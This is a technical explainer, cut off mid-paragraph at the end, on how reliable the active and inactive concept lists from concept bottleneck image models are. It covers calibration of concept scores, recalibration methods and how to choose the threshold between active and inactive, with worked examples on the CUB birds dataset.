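# How reliable are the active and inactive concepts read off an image by a concept bottleneck model?

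## What is a concept bottleneck, and how is a list of concepts read off an image?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an image in two steps. It first scores a fixed set of concepts with ordinary names, such as "black wing" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class (for a photograph of a bird, the species) from those scores. The scores make up one layer of the network. Each has a name, unlike the numbers inside most image classifiers, so a user can read the layer to see which concepts are active and which are inactive for a given photograph. That list serves as the explanation of the prediction.

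Around 2009, researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals from attributes people had chosen, but end-to-end networks, which learn everything between pixels and class from data, soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design with a method for turning any such network into one with a readable layer. The field has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025, and over 80% of the papers deal only with images. According to the survey, the concept values "themselves serve as explanations". How good those explanations are depends on how far the values can be trusted and how they are turned into a list.

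### The two stages and how to train them

A concept predictor g turns an image x into k numbers, one per concept. A class predictor f then turns those numbers into a class, so the model's prediction is f(g(x)). The concepts are called a bottleneck because f receives information about the image only through g(x).

A concept bottleneck model can be built with a few changes to an existing network. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have k neurons, called concept neurons, and add a term to the training loss that pushes each neuron's output towards the human record for one concept. For birds, their g is Inception-v3, an image network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their f is a single linear layer that, for each species, multiplies every concept value by a learned weight and adds up the results.

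Every training example consists of an image x, a class y and a set of concept annotations c, the human record of which concepts are present. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotations from the image while f learns to predict the species from the annotations. The two halves meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect predictions in place of the clean human record. Sequential training removes that mismatch: g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs, errors included. Joint training does everything at once and minimises one sum:

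class loss of f(g(x)) against y + λ × (concept losses of g(x) against c, added up over the k concepts)

The weight λ sets the balance between concept accuracy and class accuracy in training. When λ is near zero, the concept annotations have almost no effect and the result is an ordinary classifier. As λ approaches infinity, joint training becomes sequential training.

In joint training, the class loss also shapes the concept neurons, so a neuron named "grey leg" can drift towards whatever helps to tell the species apart. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, show this drift in joint models they trained on simple drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position. At λ = 1, the detected concepts agreed with the true ones 98.5% of the time. At λ = 0.01, agreement fell to 51.6%, about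 chance level, but the models still put 99.6% of the drawings in the right class, so high class accuracy is no evidence that the concept list is right.

### Birds, and two kinds of annotation

Most of the evidence about concept lists comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, collected from Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, which later let researchers check where in the picture a concept score comes from.

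These records are image-level annotations, meaning that each describes a particular photograph. They are noisy because each came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and workers can disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced them with class-level annotations, made by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have "black wing" ticked, every crow photograph is labeled as having a black wing. They then dropped every concept that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Nearly everyone who trains a concept bottleneck on CUB has used this version since, although a class-level annotation can mark grey legs as present in a photograph where a branch hides them.

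The accuracies from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers still measure themselves against them.

| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 |

The standard network has no concept neurons, so its concept error comes from a probe, a linear classifier trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's internal values. The bottleneck lowered species accuracy by between two and seven percentage points, least with joint training, and made the concepts much easier to recover. The joint model used λ = 0.01, the same value that badly degraded the concepts in the coloured-shapes experiment. The two values are hard to compare because Koh and colleagues add up the loss over 112 concepts, which gives their concept terms a total weight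 of about 1.1, against 1 for the class loss.

Recent retrainings give similar results. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, got 72.6% species accuracy and 94.8% concept accuracy from a joint model with a smaller image network. All of these concept figures measure agreement with the class-level annotations, not with what one can see in the photograph.

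### From a raw number to "active"

The raw output of a concept neuron is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

The result is the concept score, which is exactly 0.5 for a logit of 0, close to 1 for large positive logits and close to 0 for large negative ones. Koh and colleagues write the score as the probability that the concept is present, but that reading calls for caution because their training pushes scores upwards. Most concepts are absent from most images (the imbalance is about 1 to 9 on average), so they weighted the loss to make the rarer positive cases count for more.

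A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the scores into a list. A concept is labeled "active" if its score is at or above the threshold and "inactive" if its score is below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a concept is inactive exactly when its logit is negative, because the sigmoid rises with the logit and equals 0.5 when the logit is zero.

Take one photograph and four concepts, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Logit | Concept score | Concept label |
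|---|---|---|---|
| black wing | 3.2 | 0.96 | active |
| grey leg | 0.1 | 0.52 | active |
| hooked bill | −0.1 | 0.48 | inactive |
| yellow belly | −2.5 | 0.08 | inactive |

The user learns from the list that the bird has a black wing and a grey leg, and that it lacks a hooked bill and a yellow belly. The list doesn't show the scores behind these labels. "Grey leg" (0.52) and "hooked bill" (0.48) get opposite labels although their scores are almost the same, while "grey leg" gets the same label as "black wing" (0.96). A change of slightly more than 0.1 in the logit would flip the label for "grey leg" or "hooked bill", whereas "black wing" would need a change of more than 3.2.

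Knab and colleagues point out that an "inactive" value, one near zero, can mean weak evidence that the concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, or no information either way. A score of 0.08 for "yellow belly" might come from a photograph that shows a white belly, or from one in which the belly is out of view and the neuron's output is low because few birds have yellow bellies. Scores in the middle are also ambiguous, since 0.52 for "grey leg" could reflect doubt about the leg or a leg that is only somewhat grey.

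### What the class predictor receives

In most models, f does not use the labels, which only summarize the concepts for the reader. A soft bottleneck instead passes f continuous values, either the scores or the logits. Continuous values paired with a linear f are by far the most common design in the survey by Knab and colleagues. The sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues pass logits, and when they passed scores to a joint model's f instead, its species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. With logits and equal weights, "black wing" in the example adds 32 times as much to a species' total as "grey leg" does (3.2 against 0.1), though both are listed as "active".

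A hard bottleneck passes only binary concept values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a version in which the model cuts each sigmoid score at a threshold and passes the resulting list to f, so the list is exactly the input to f. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) instead draw many binary lists at random according to the scores and average the class prediction over them. "Grey leg" would be present in about 52% of these lists, and the prediction would not come from any single list. They prefer binary values because continuous ones allow leakage, in which class information that the named concepts do not express passes through the bottleneck.

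The concept embedding model, or CEM, instead passes more information about each concept to f. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept two vectors, one for its active state and one for its inactive state, both computed afresh for each image. The model predicts a score from the pair and uses it to blend them, so for "grey leg" f would receive 0.52 times the active vector plus 0.48 times the inactive one. The user gets the 0.52 as the explanation, but f gets the blended vector, which can carry much more information. This improves accuracy on species. In the retraining by Saralajew and colleagues, the CEM named 76.9% of the species correctly, about four points more than the ordinary joint model, at practically the same concept accuracy (94.9%).

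### Five meanings of "reliable"

Such a list can be reliable in five ways, and it may be reliable in some but not others.

A concept label is correct if it matches what is visible in the image. The scores behind the labels are calibrated if, among all cases with a score of p, the concept is present in a fraction p. Calibrated scores can easily produce wrong labels. Suppose that one bird in ten has grey legs and that the neuron gives every photograph a score of 0.1. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but every photograph is labelled "inactive", which is right nine times out of ten and misses every bird with grey legs.

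Labels are stable if they stay the same when the same architecture is retrained on the same data from a different random start. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint models on CUB and compared their scores on a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird from the cuckoo family. All five scored "black wing" at 0.99 or higher. Their scores for "grey leg" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, so the concept was active in three models and inactive in two. One list alone would not show that the leg colour depended on the random start. The models disagreed here even though they detect concepts well on average, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 (the mean of the accuracy on images that have the concept and the accuracy on images that lack it).

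A list of concepts is faithful if it matches what the prediction depended on. Saralajew and colleagues tested a CEM by blurring the body part that a concept names, such as the wing for "black wing". The concept score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user comparing the explanations before and after blurring would often see the same labels next to a different species. The list left out whatever changed the prediction, even though the same kind of model scored 94.9% on concept accuracy.

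The blurring test is also relevant to grounding, which is how much a concept score depends on the image region that shows the concept. A score for "black wing" that hardly changes when the wing is blurred out is poorly grounded, however often it is right. Class-level annotations make poor grounding easy to miss. As Saralajew and colleagues note, a model could recognise the species by any means, copy that species' row of annotations, and reach 100% concept accuracy without using the wing or the leg. They found a milder version of this in a model that computed every score from small image patches, where the scores for wing, body and tail concepts came mostly from the head, the part that best identifies the species. Faithfulness does not guarantee grounding either. A hard bottleneck that thresholds its scores is faithful by construction, because f receives only the labels, but its "black wing"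 label can still come from the bird's head.

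## Does a concept score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance that the concept is present?

It is tempting to read a score of 0.8 for "grey leg" as an 80% chance that the bird has grey legs. That reading is right only if the neuron is calibrated. Write c = 1 when the concept is present and s for the score. Calibration for this one concept means

P(c = 1 | s = p) = p, for every score p that the neuron gives.

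The 80% figure describes all the photographs with a score of 0.8 as a group. It doesn't identify the 20% without grey legs.

### Why training aims at probabilities and can miss them

Concept neurons learn by minimising cross-entropy. A score of v costs −log v if the concept is present and −log(1 − v) if it is absent. Suppose that, among photographs that look like this one, a fraction q show grey legs. The average loss is then

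L(v) = −q log v − (1 − q) log(1 − v)

and its slope is (v − q) / (v(1 − v)). The slope is negative when v is below q and positive when v is above it, so the loss is lowest at v = q. With q = 0.8, the loss is 0.50 at a score of 0.8, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.93 at 0.99. A network that was free to give any image any score, and that minimised the true average loss, would therefore end up with the true conditional probability, which is calibrated.

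Real networks have less freedom. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with a single input x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true chance of a positive is 0.5. Logistic regression, which passes a linear function of x through the sigmoid, can't stay flat at 0.5 and then jump. Its best-fitting curve climbs from about 0.19 to about 0.81 over that stretch, so a case that scores 0.8 has a 50% chance of being positive. A concept neuron is a logistic regression on features the network has learned. The network can reshape those features, which helps, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

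Networks also minimise the loss on their training images, and once a network gets nearly all of those right, it can lower the loss further only by making its scores more extreme. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw this in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, it overfitted the cross-entropy loss, so its probabilities got worse even as its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Many newer networks are well calibrated without any correction. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is because their training sets are so large that training loss and test loss are nearly the same. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, and its class-level annotations are the same for every photograph of a species, so concept bottlenecks trained on it probably behave more like the older networks.

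Apart from a constant, a concept logit is the length of the image's feature vector, times the length of the concept's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. Lengths are positive, so the angle alone determines the logit's sign, and so whether a threshold of 0.5 marks the concept "active" or "inactive". Saralajew and colleagues found that in a standard bottleneck on CUB, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and photographs with long feature vectors tended to get extreme scores for many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths at 1 only lowered concept accuracy from 82.8% to 81.6%. How close a score is to 0 or 1 may therefore have little to do with how well the image matches the concept.

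The class weights that Koh and colleagues used move the scores by an amount one can calculate. If cases with the concept count w times as much in the loss, the minimum shifts from q to

v = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

which is the same as adding log w to the logit. A weight of 9 would balance a concept that is present in one image out of ten. With that weight, a neuron that had learned its task perfectly would give a score of 0.5 where the true chance is 10%, and a score of 0.8 where it is 31%.

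In joint training, the class loss also affects the concept score v. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is v − q. If g is the slope of the class loss with respect to the same logit, the joint loss is lowest where λ(v − q) + g = 0, so v = q − g/λ. With λ = 0.01, a g of only −0.002 raises the score by 0.2. Saralajew and colleagues found that adding the class loss to a model that scores concepts from small image patches cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

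### Measuring the error

Few photographs score exactly 0.8, so the usual measure groups scores into bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the mean score in a bin and the fraction of its cases in which the concept is present, weighted by the number of cases in the bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |fraction present − mean score|

Here is an invented example with 100 photographs and the concept "grey leg".

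| Score range | Photographs | Mean score | Fraction with grey legs | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.09. The 60 easy photographs with the lowest scores keep this average low, even though a photograph with a score of about 0.9 has only a 60% chance of showing grey legs.

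The Brier score is the mean of (s − c)² over all cases and needs no bins. It penalises both miscalibration and lack of information. If every photograph in the table scores exactly its bin's mean, the Brier score is 0.137. The weighted average of the squared gaps accounts for 0.023 of this, and the other 0.114 would remain even if each score matched the fraction of photographs in its bin that have the concept. It follows that the Brier score can never be smaller than the square of the ECE, which is useful for comparing papers.

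The weakness of ECE is that someone has to choose the bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, point out that this choice can change the result a lot and lets an analyst fudge it, on purpose or by accident. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin, while a narrow bin holds too few cases to average out random variation. With one photograph per bin, a perfectly calibrated neuron with scores close to 0.5 would get an ECE of about 0.5, because each photograph either shows the concept or doesn't. The formula also varies, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight each bin by its width instead of its number of cases, which gives about 0.18 for the table.

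They recommend a cumulative error, the ECCE, which has no bins. One sorts the n cases by score and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and score:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (c_j − s_j), summed over the k lowest scores

For a calibrated neuron, the total stays close to zero. ECCE-MAD is the total's largest distance from zero, and ECCE-R is its highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting value of zero. In the table, the total is 0 after the first bin and then −0.01, −0.03, −0.06 and −0.09. Both versions of ECCE come to about 0.09, the same as the ECE, because all the scores that are wrong are too high. Chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated neuron an average ECCE-R of at most about 0.8/√n, or 0.01 for the 5,800 test photographs of CUB. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), experiments on synthetic data have shown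 that ECCE, unlike ECE, can tell calibrated classifiers from miscalibrated ones as the sample grows.

### Small errors in one set of models

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the calibration of five kinds of bottleneck, training each with ten random seeds. They used CUB with class-level annotations, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and its 143 concept labels came from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. Calibration on CIFAR-10 therefore means agreement with CLIP. The synthetic dataset was built so that each of its 100 concepts is present in about half of its 50,000 cases.

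The five models are a jointly trained hard bottleneck, a CEM, an autoregressive bottleneck, and two versions of a stochastic model proposed in the same paper. The autoregressive bottleneck predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier ones to predict each new one. The stochastic model predicts a joint normal distribution over all the logits, so that related concepts vary together. One version learns a single set of correlations for the whole dataset, and the other predicts new correlations for each image. All values are percentages, and lower is better.

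| Model | CUB Brier | CUB ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | Synthetic Brier | Synthetic ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 3.93 | 2.44 | 10.42 | 4.93 | 28.79 | 22.38 |
| CEM | 4.04 | 3.25 | 11.06 | 7.11 | 29.32 | 23.55 |
| Autoregressive | 3.75 | 2.73 | 10.70 | 6.07 | 24.84 | 13.54 |
| Stochastic, one set of correlations | 3.87 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 2.88 | 27.73 | 20.10 |
| Stochastic, per image | 3.64 | 1.85 | 9.84 | 2.22 | 25.58 | 15.57 |

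On CUB, the standard deviation of the ECE across seeds is below 0.1 points for each model, so the differences between the hard bottleneck, the CEM and the per-image stochastic model are not due to chance. The stochastic model may do well because it averages over many possible logits, which makes its scores less extreme. For example, if a logit is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average score is 0.86, while the sigmoid of the average logit, 3, is 0.95.

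On the synthetic data, four of the five models have a worse Brier score than a model that always gives a score of 0.5, which would get a Brier score of 25% and an ECE of zero. Their labels were right only about 62% of the time, and the scores did not reflect how uncertain the labels were.

The low ECE on CUB is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, prove that an overconfident classifier's ECE can hardly exceed its error rate, since an accurate classifier's confidence can't be much higher than its accuracy. The hard bottleneck got 94.97% of the concepts on CUB right, so overconfidence could have produced an ECE of at most about 5%. Its ECE was 2.44%, about half that limit, and the CEM's was 3.25%, about two thirds of its limit. On CIFAR-10, the hard bottleneck got only 85.5% of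 the labels right, and its ECE of 4.93% is about a third of the limit.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues do not state whether they computed the ECE for each concept separately or pooled the scores of all 112. Pooling can hide errors in individual concepts. For example, if black wings are present in every photograph with a "black wing" score of 0.8, but grey legs are present in only 60% of those with a "grey leg" score of 0.8, and both groups are the same size, then the pooled bin has a mean score of 0.8 and a fraction of 0.8, so its gap is zero. Absent concepts also dominate the average. If four fifths of all scores are correctly close to zero, a pooled ECE of 2.44% is compatible with an average gap of 12 percentage points among the rest.

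Computing the error for each concept and then averaging, as Panchenko and colleagues do for classes, stops errors in different concepts from cancelling. But the average can still hide a large error in one neuron. If the "grey leg" neuron is off by 0.5 on average and the other 111 neurons are perfect, the average error across all 112 is 0.0045. A user who cares about leg colour needs the error for that neuron.

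### Large errors in another

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) found far larger errors in *Concepts Worth Having*. They measured ECCE-R on CUB, rendered 3D shapes (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA) and photographs of skin lesions (Derma). The models they tested include an ordinary bottleneck trained on all the concept annotations and LaBo, which takes its concept scores directly from CLIP. Their own model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method, to extend the human annotations of 340 images to other images that CLIP represents similarly. The table also gives the share of concept values that are positive in each dataset and two simple calculations based on it.

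| Dataset | Positives | 0.5 − positives | Ordinary bottleneck | 1 − positives | LaBo | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| CUB | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Derma | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The 0.38 on Shapes3d is puzzling because the same model detects the concepts almost perfectly, with a concept F1 of 0.99 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). Debole and colleagues don't explain it, but their other measures suggest that the scores are too high. ECCE-MAD and the binned error are also 0.38, and the three agree when all the errors go in the same direction. Only 14% of the concepts are present, so the scores can't be too low by 0.38 on average. They must be too high, with a mean of about 0.52. Even if every present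 concept scored 1, the absent ones would average 0.44. The limit on overconfidence also supports this, because a model that is right 99% of the time can have an error of 0.38 only if it is underconfident. Here, that would mean absent concepts score just low enough to be labelled absent.

The simple calculations in the table fit this interpretation. The ordinary bottleneck's errors are close to what they would be if its scores averaged 0.5 on every dataset, and LaBo's are close to what they would be if all its scores were near 1. LaBo's scores are similarities that were not trained to be probabilities, so its 0.89 mostly reflects their scale.

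It is unclear why the ordinary bottleneck's scores average 0.5. Debole and colleagues reweighted the loss on imbalanced datasets, which pushes scores up, but only slightly when the image leaves little doubt. With a weight of 6, a true chance of 1% becomes a score of 0.06, far below 0.44. Better learning made no difference either, since the same architecture trained on only 0.71% of the Shapes3d annotations had a much lower F1 (0.77) but almost the same calibration error (0.39). This suggests a common cause in how they trained the models or processed the scores before measuring them, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

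The concept scores were much better calibrated in one paper than in the other, and differences in how the papers measured calibration cannot fully explain the gap. On CUB, both used a ResNet-18 image network and the same 112 concepts. An average error of 0.32 would imply a Brier score of at least 0.32², or about 0.10, but the hard bottleneck of Vandenhirtz and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.039. Knowing that a model is a concept bottleneck trained on CUB is therefore not enough to tell whether its score of 0.8 means a chance close to 80%.

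The Gaussian process shows that good calibration is possible with few annotations. Its calibration error of 0.02 on Derma is about what a perfectly calibrated model could have by chance with 2,000 test images. The CLIP features don't fully explain this result, because linear classifiers trained on the same features had errors of 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA.

### Present in the species or present in the photograph?

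Vandenhirtz and colleagues calculate all their CUB figures using the class-level annotations as the truth. If a score of 0.8 for "grey legs" is calibrated against these annotations, 80% of the photographs with that score belong to species that usually have grey legs, whether or not the legs are visible.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level annotations with what the original annotators recorded for each photograph. The two matched on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when counting only the annotations marked as most certain. In 64–65% of the mismatches, the annotator recorded a concept that the class-level annotation marks as absent. In the rest, the concept is typical of the species but the annotator did not record it for that photograph.

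These figures allow a rough conversion. Assume that 20% of the class-level annotations are positive, the share that Debole and colleagues give for CUB. When the class-level annotation is positive, the annotator recorded the concept about 68% of the time, and when it is negative, about 15% of the time. If the score carries no further information about the individual photograph, a perfectly calibrated 0.8 then means a chance of

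0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.57

that an annotator would have recorded the concept in this photograph. The figure is an average over very different concepts, and the annotators made mistakes too, so some of the shortfall is their error. A lower share of positives, such as the one in ten suggested by the imbalance that Koh and colleagues describe, would make it lower still. Either way, a model can have an ECE of zero on CUB while its scores are far from the chance that one can see the concept.

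### Recalibrating a concept neuron

One can correct the scores after training without touching the network. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe for a single yes-or-no output, replaces the score σ(ℓ) by

σ(aℓ + b)

and chooses the numbers a and b that minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. Each concept gets its own pair. For the "grey leg" neuron in the invented table, a = 0.6 and b = −0.9 work well. They turn mean scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 into 0.07, 0.20, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.60, and the ECE falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.48, which a threshold of 0.5 would turn from "active" into "inactive".

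Fitting Platt scaling also tests whether a neuron is calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its scores can lower the expected loss. If Platt scaling clearly lowers the loss on images not used for the fit, the neuron was miscalibrated.

Temperature scaling is simpler. It divides the logit by a single number T, which is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective for networks that choose among many classes. It suits concept neurons less well because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and a 0.5 from the "grey leg" neuron corresponds to a 30% chance that the concept is present. With b fixed at 0, it also can't undo a class weight, which adds log w to every logit, whereas Platt scaling can with a = 1 and b = −log w. Temperature scaling never changes a label at a threshold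 of 0.5.

Fitting a separate correction for each concept matters because some neurons may be much more overconfident than others. Panchenko and colleagues made this argument for classes and found that separate corrections usually work better, especially on imbalanced data. However, rare concepts have few positive examples to fit. Each of the rarest concepts in CUB belongs to ten of the 200 species, so a validation set of 1,200 photographs contains about 60 positive examples of it. That should be enough to fit two parameters, but not a more flexible curve.

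Neither method adds information, since two photographs with the same logit get the same new score, even if the leg is visible in one and hidden in the other. Both methods also keep photographs in the same order as long as a is positive. If the held-out annotations are class-level, the corrected scores are calibrated to the species. Both methods assume that new photographs resemble the held-out ones. In a soft bottleneck, if only the displayed score is corrected, the class predictor still uses the old logits, so the user no longer sees the number that the model used.

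Even a calibrated score doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. A score of 0.5 can reflect uncertainty that more data could reduce or ambiguity in the image itself, and recalibration can't separate the two. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates them separately. It gives each concept an interval whose width depends on how much several prediction heads disagree, and it adds a separate output trained to match disagreement among human annotators where such data exist. In the paper's experiments, disagreement among the heads correlated with wrong predictions, and the separate output closely matched annotator disagreement.

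## Where should the line between active and inactive be drawn?

Whether a calibrated score of 0.3 for "grey leg" should count as active depends on what the list is for. A threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest wrong labels, but a lower threshold suits other sensible aims.

### A threshold for each aim

Let p be the calibrated chance that the concept is present. The label "active" is then a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and "inactive" is a miss with probability p. If a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN, "active" is the cheaper label when p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP, or

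p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for calling a concept active is the usual 0.5. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/6, or about 0.17. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, cite a colorectal cancer example in which missing a cancer is 89 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/90.

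Balanced accuracy counts images with the concept and images without it equally, however rare the concept is. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove that the lowest possible balanced error is the average, over all images, of

½ × min{ p/θ, (1 − p)/(1 − θ) }

where θ is the prevalence. Inside the brackets, p/θ is the price of the label "inactive" and (1 − p)/(1 − θ) is the price of "active". The prices are equal at p = θ, so the best threshold is the prevalence itself.

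The F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN count correct detections, false alarms and misses. The denominator equals the number of images labelled "active" plus the number that have the concept. Labelling one more image "active" therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, which raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1. It follows that the best threshold is half the best F1 the neuron can reach, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. It can't exceed 0.5, because F1 can't exceed 1. According to *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024), the same threshold is also best for the Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN).

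In an invented example, a calibrated neuron scores 1,500 photographs: 100 each at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, 300 at 0.1, and 800 at 0. The concept is present in 300 of the 1,500, a prevalence of 0.2. The penalty is 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

| Lowest score labelled "active" | Misses | False alarms | Wrong labels | Cost | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 360 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
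| 0.3 | 30 | 130 | 160 | 280 | 0.896 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.833 | 0.60 |

The photographs that score 0.3 are active under the cost rule (threshold 0.17) and the balanced-accuracy rule (0.2). They are inactive under the F1 rule (half of 0.80, or 0.4) and at a threshold of 0.5. The neuron is perfectly calibrated, so the right label depends on the aim and can't be determined from the scores alone.

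F1 is awkward to use for deciding whether a concept is active in a single image, because the threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the other images in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an image with a 0.1 probability of containing the concept. The concept should be marked active if that is the highest probability in the batch. If all the other images in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the concept should be marked inactive in the same image.

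The F1 rule also gives strange results when a neuron has learned nothing. Suppose one bird in ten has grey legs and the neuron gives every photograph a score of 0.1. The best possible F1 is then 0.18, and the F1 threshold is half of that, 0.09. Every bird therefore gets the label "active", and nine in ten of those labels are wrong. Lipton and colleagues discuss this problem for a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If the system loses the features that predict a rare term, it will assign that term often when it uses the threshold with the best F1.

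The best threshold also depends on how F1 is combined across concepts. Averaging the F1 scores of individual concepts gives each concept its own best threshold, while pooling all the labels into one F1 gives a single best threshold for every concept.

The cost rule needs only p and the two costs, so it suits a list that explains one photograph, if someone can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It also assumes that the scores are calibrated. Rothblum and Yona work out which threshold has the smallest worst-case loss when the scores may be off by a given amount. Their threshold differs from the ordinary cost threshold only if the costs are unequal enough, and then it shifts to avoid the worse mistake. In one of their examples, the ordinary threshold for treating a patient is 0.05 and the patient's predicted risk is 0.04. Treatment may still be the better choice, because underestimating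 the risk would do far more harm than overestimating it.

### A threshold of 0.5 means different things in different models

Weighting positive cases by w turns a true chance of p into a score of wp / (wp + 1 − p). That score reaches 0.5 when wp = 1 − p, so a threshold of 0.5 labels a concept "active" whenever

p ≥ 1 / (1 + w)

Koh and colleagues weight each concept by its own imbalance, so w = (1 − θ)/θ, where θ is the concept's prevalence. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true chance of 1/(1 + w) = θ that the concept is active, at least for neurons that learn only from the concept loss. Setting the threshold at 0.5 therefore favors balanced accuracy and allows many false alarms for rare concepts.

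*DF-CBM* (2026), a bottleneck for detecting deepfakes, uses the same ratio of negatives to positives. It also gives less weight to negative labels on fake images, where annotators may have overlooked an artefact, and this lowers the effective threshold further. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which gets its concept labels from a vision-language model, trains with unweighted cross-entropy, so a score of 0.5 should mean a 50% chance that the concept is present. The meaning of 0.5 can change even within a paper. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes weighted concept losses on every dataset except CelebA, where weighting made training unstable.

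Suppose the chance of grey legs in a particular photograph is 0.3 and their prevalence is 0.2. An unweighted neuron that has learned its task perfectly scores 0.3 and gets the label "inactive", while a neuron with w = 4 that has learned the same thing scores 0.63 and gets the label "active". Two models can therefore show opposite labels even when both have learned the same probability of grey legs.

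*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters at about the same prevalence that Debole and colleagues give for CUB. It used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the patient's age and two features of the tumour. Of the 3,369 patients, 20% had malignant tumours.

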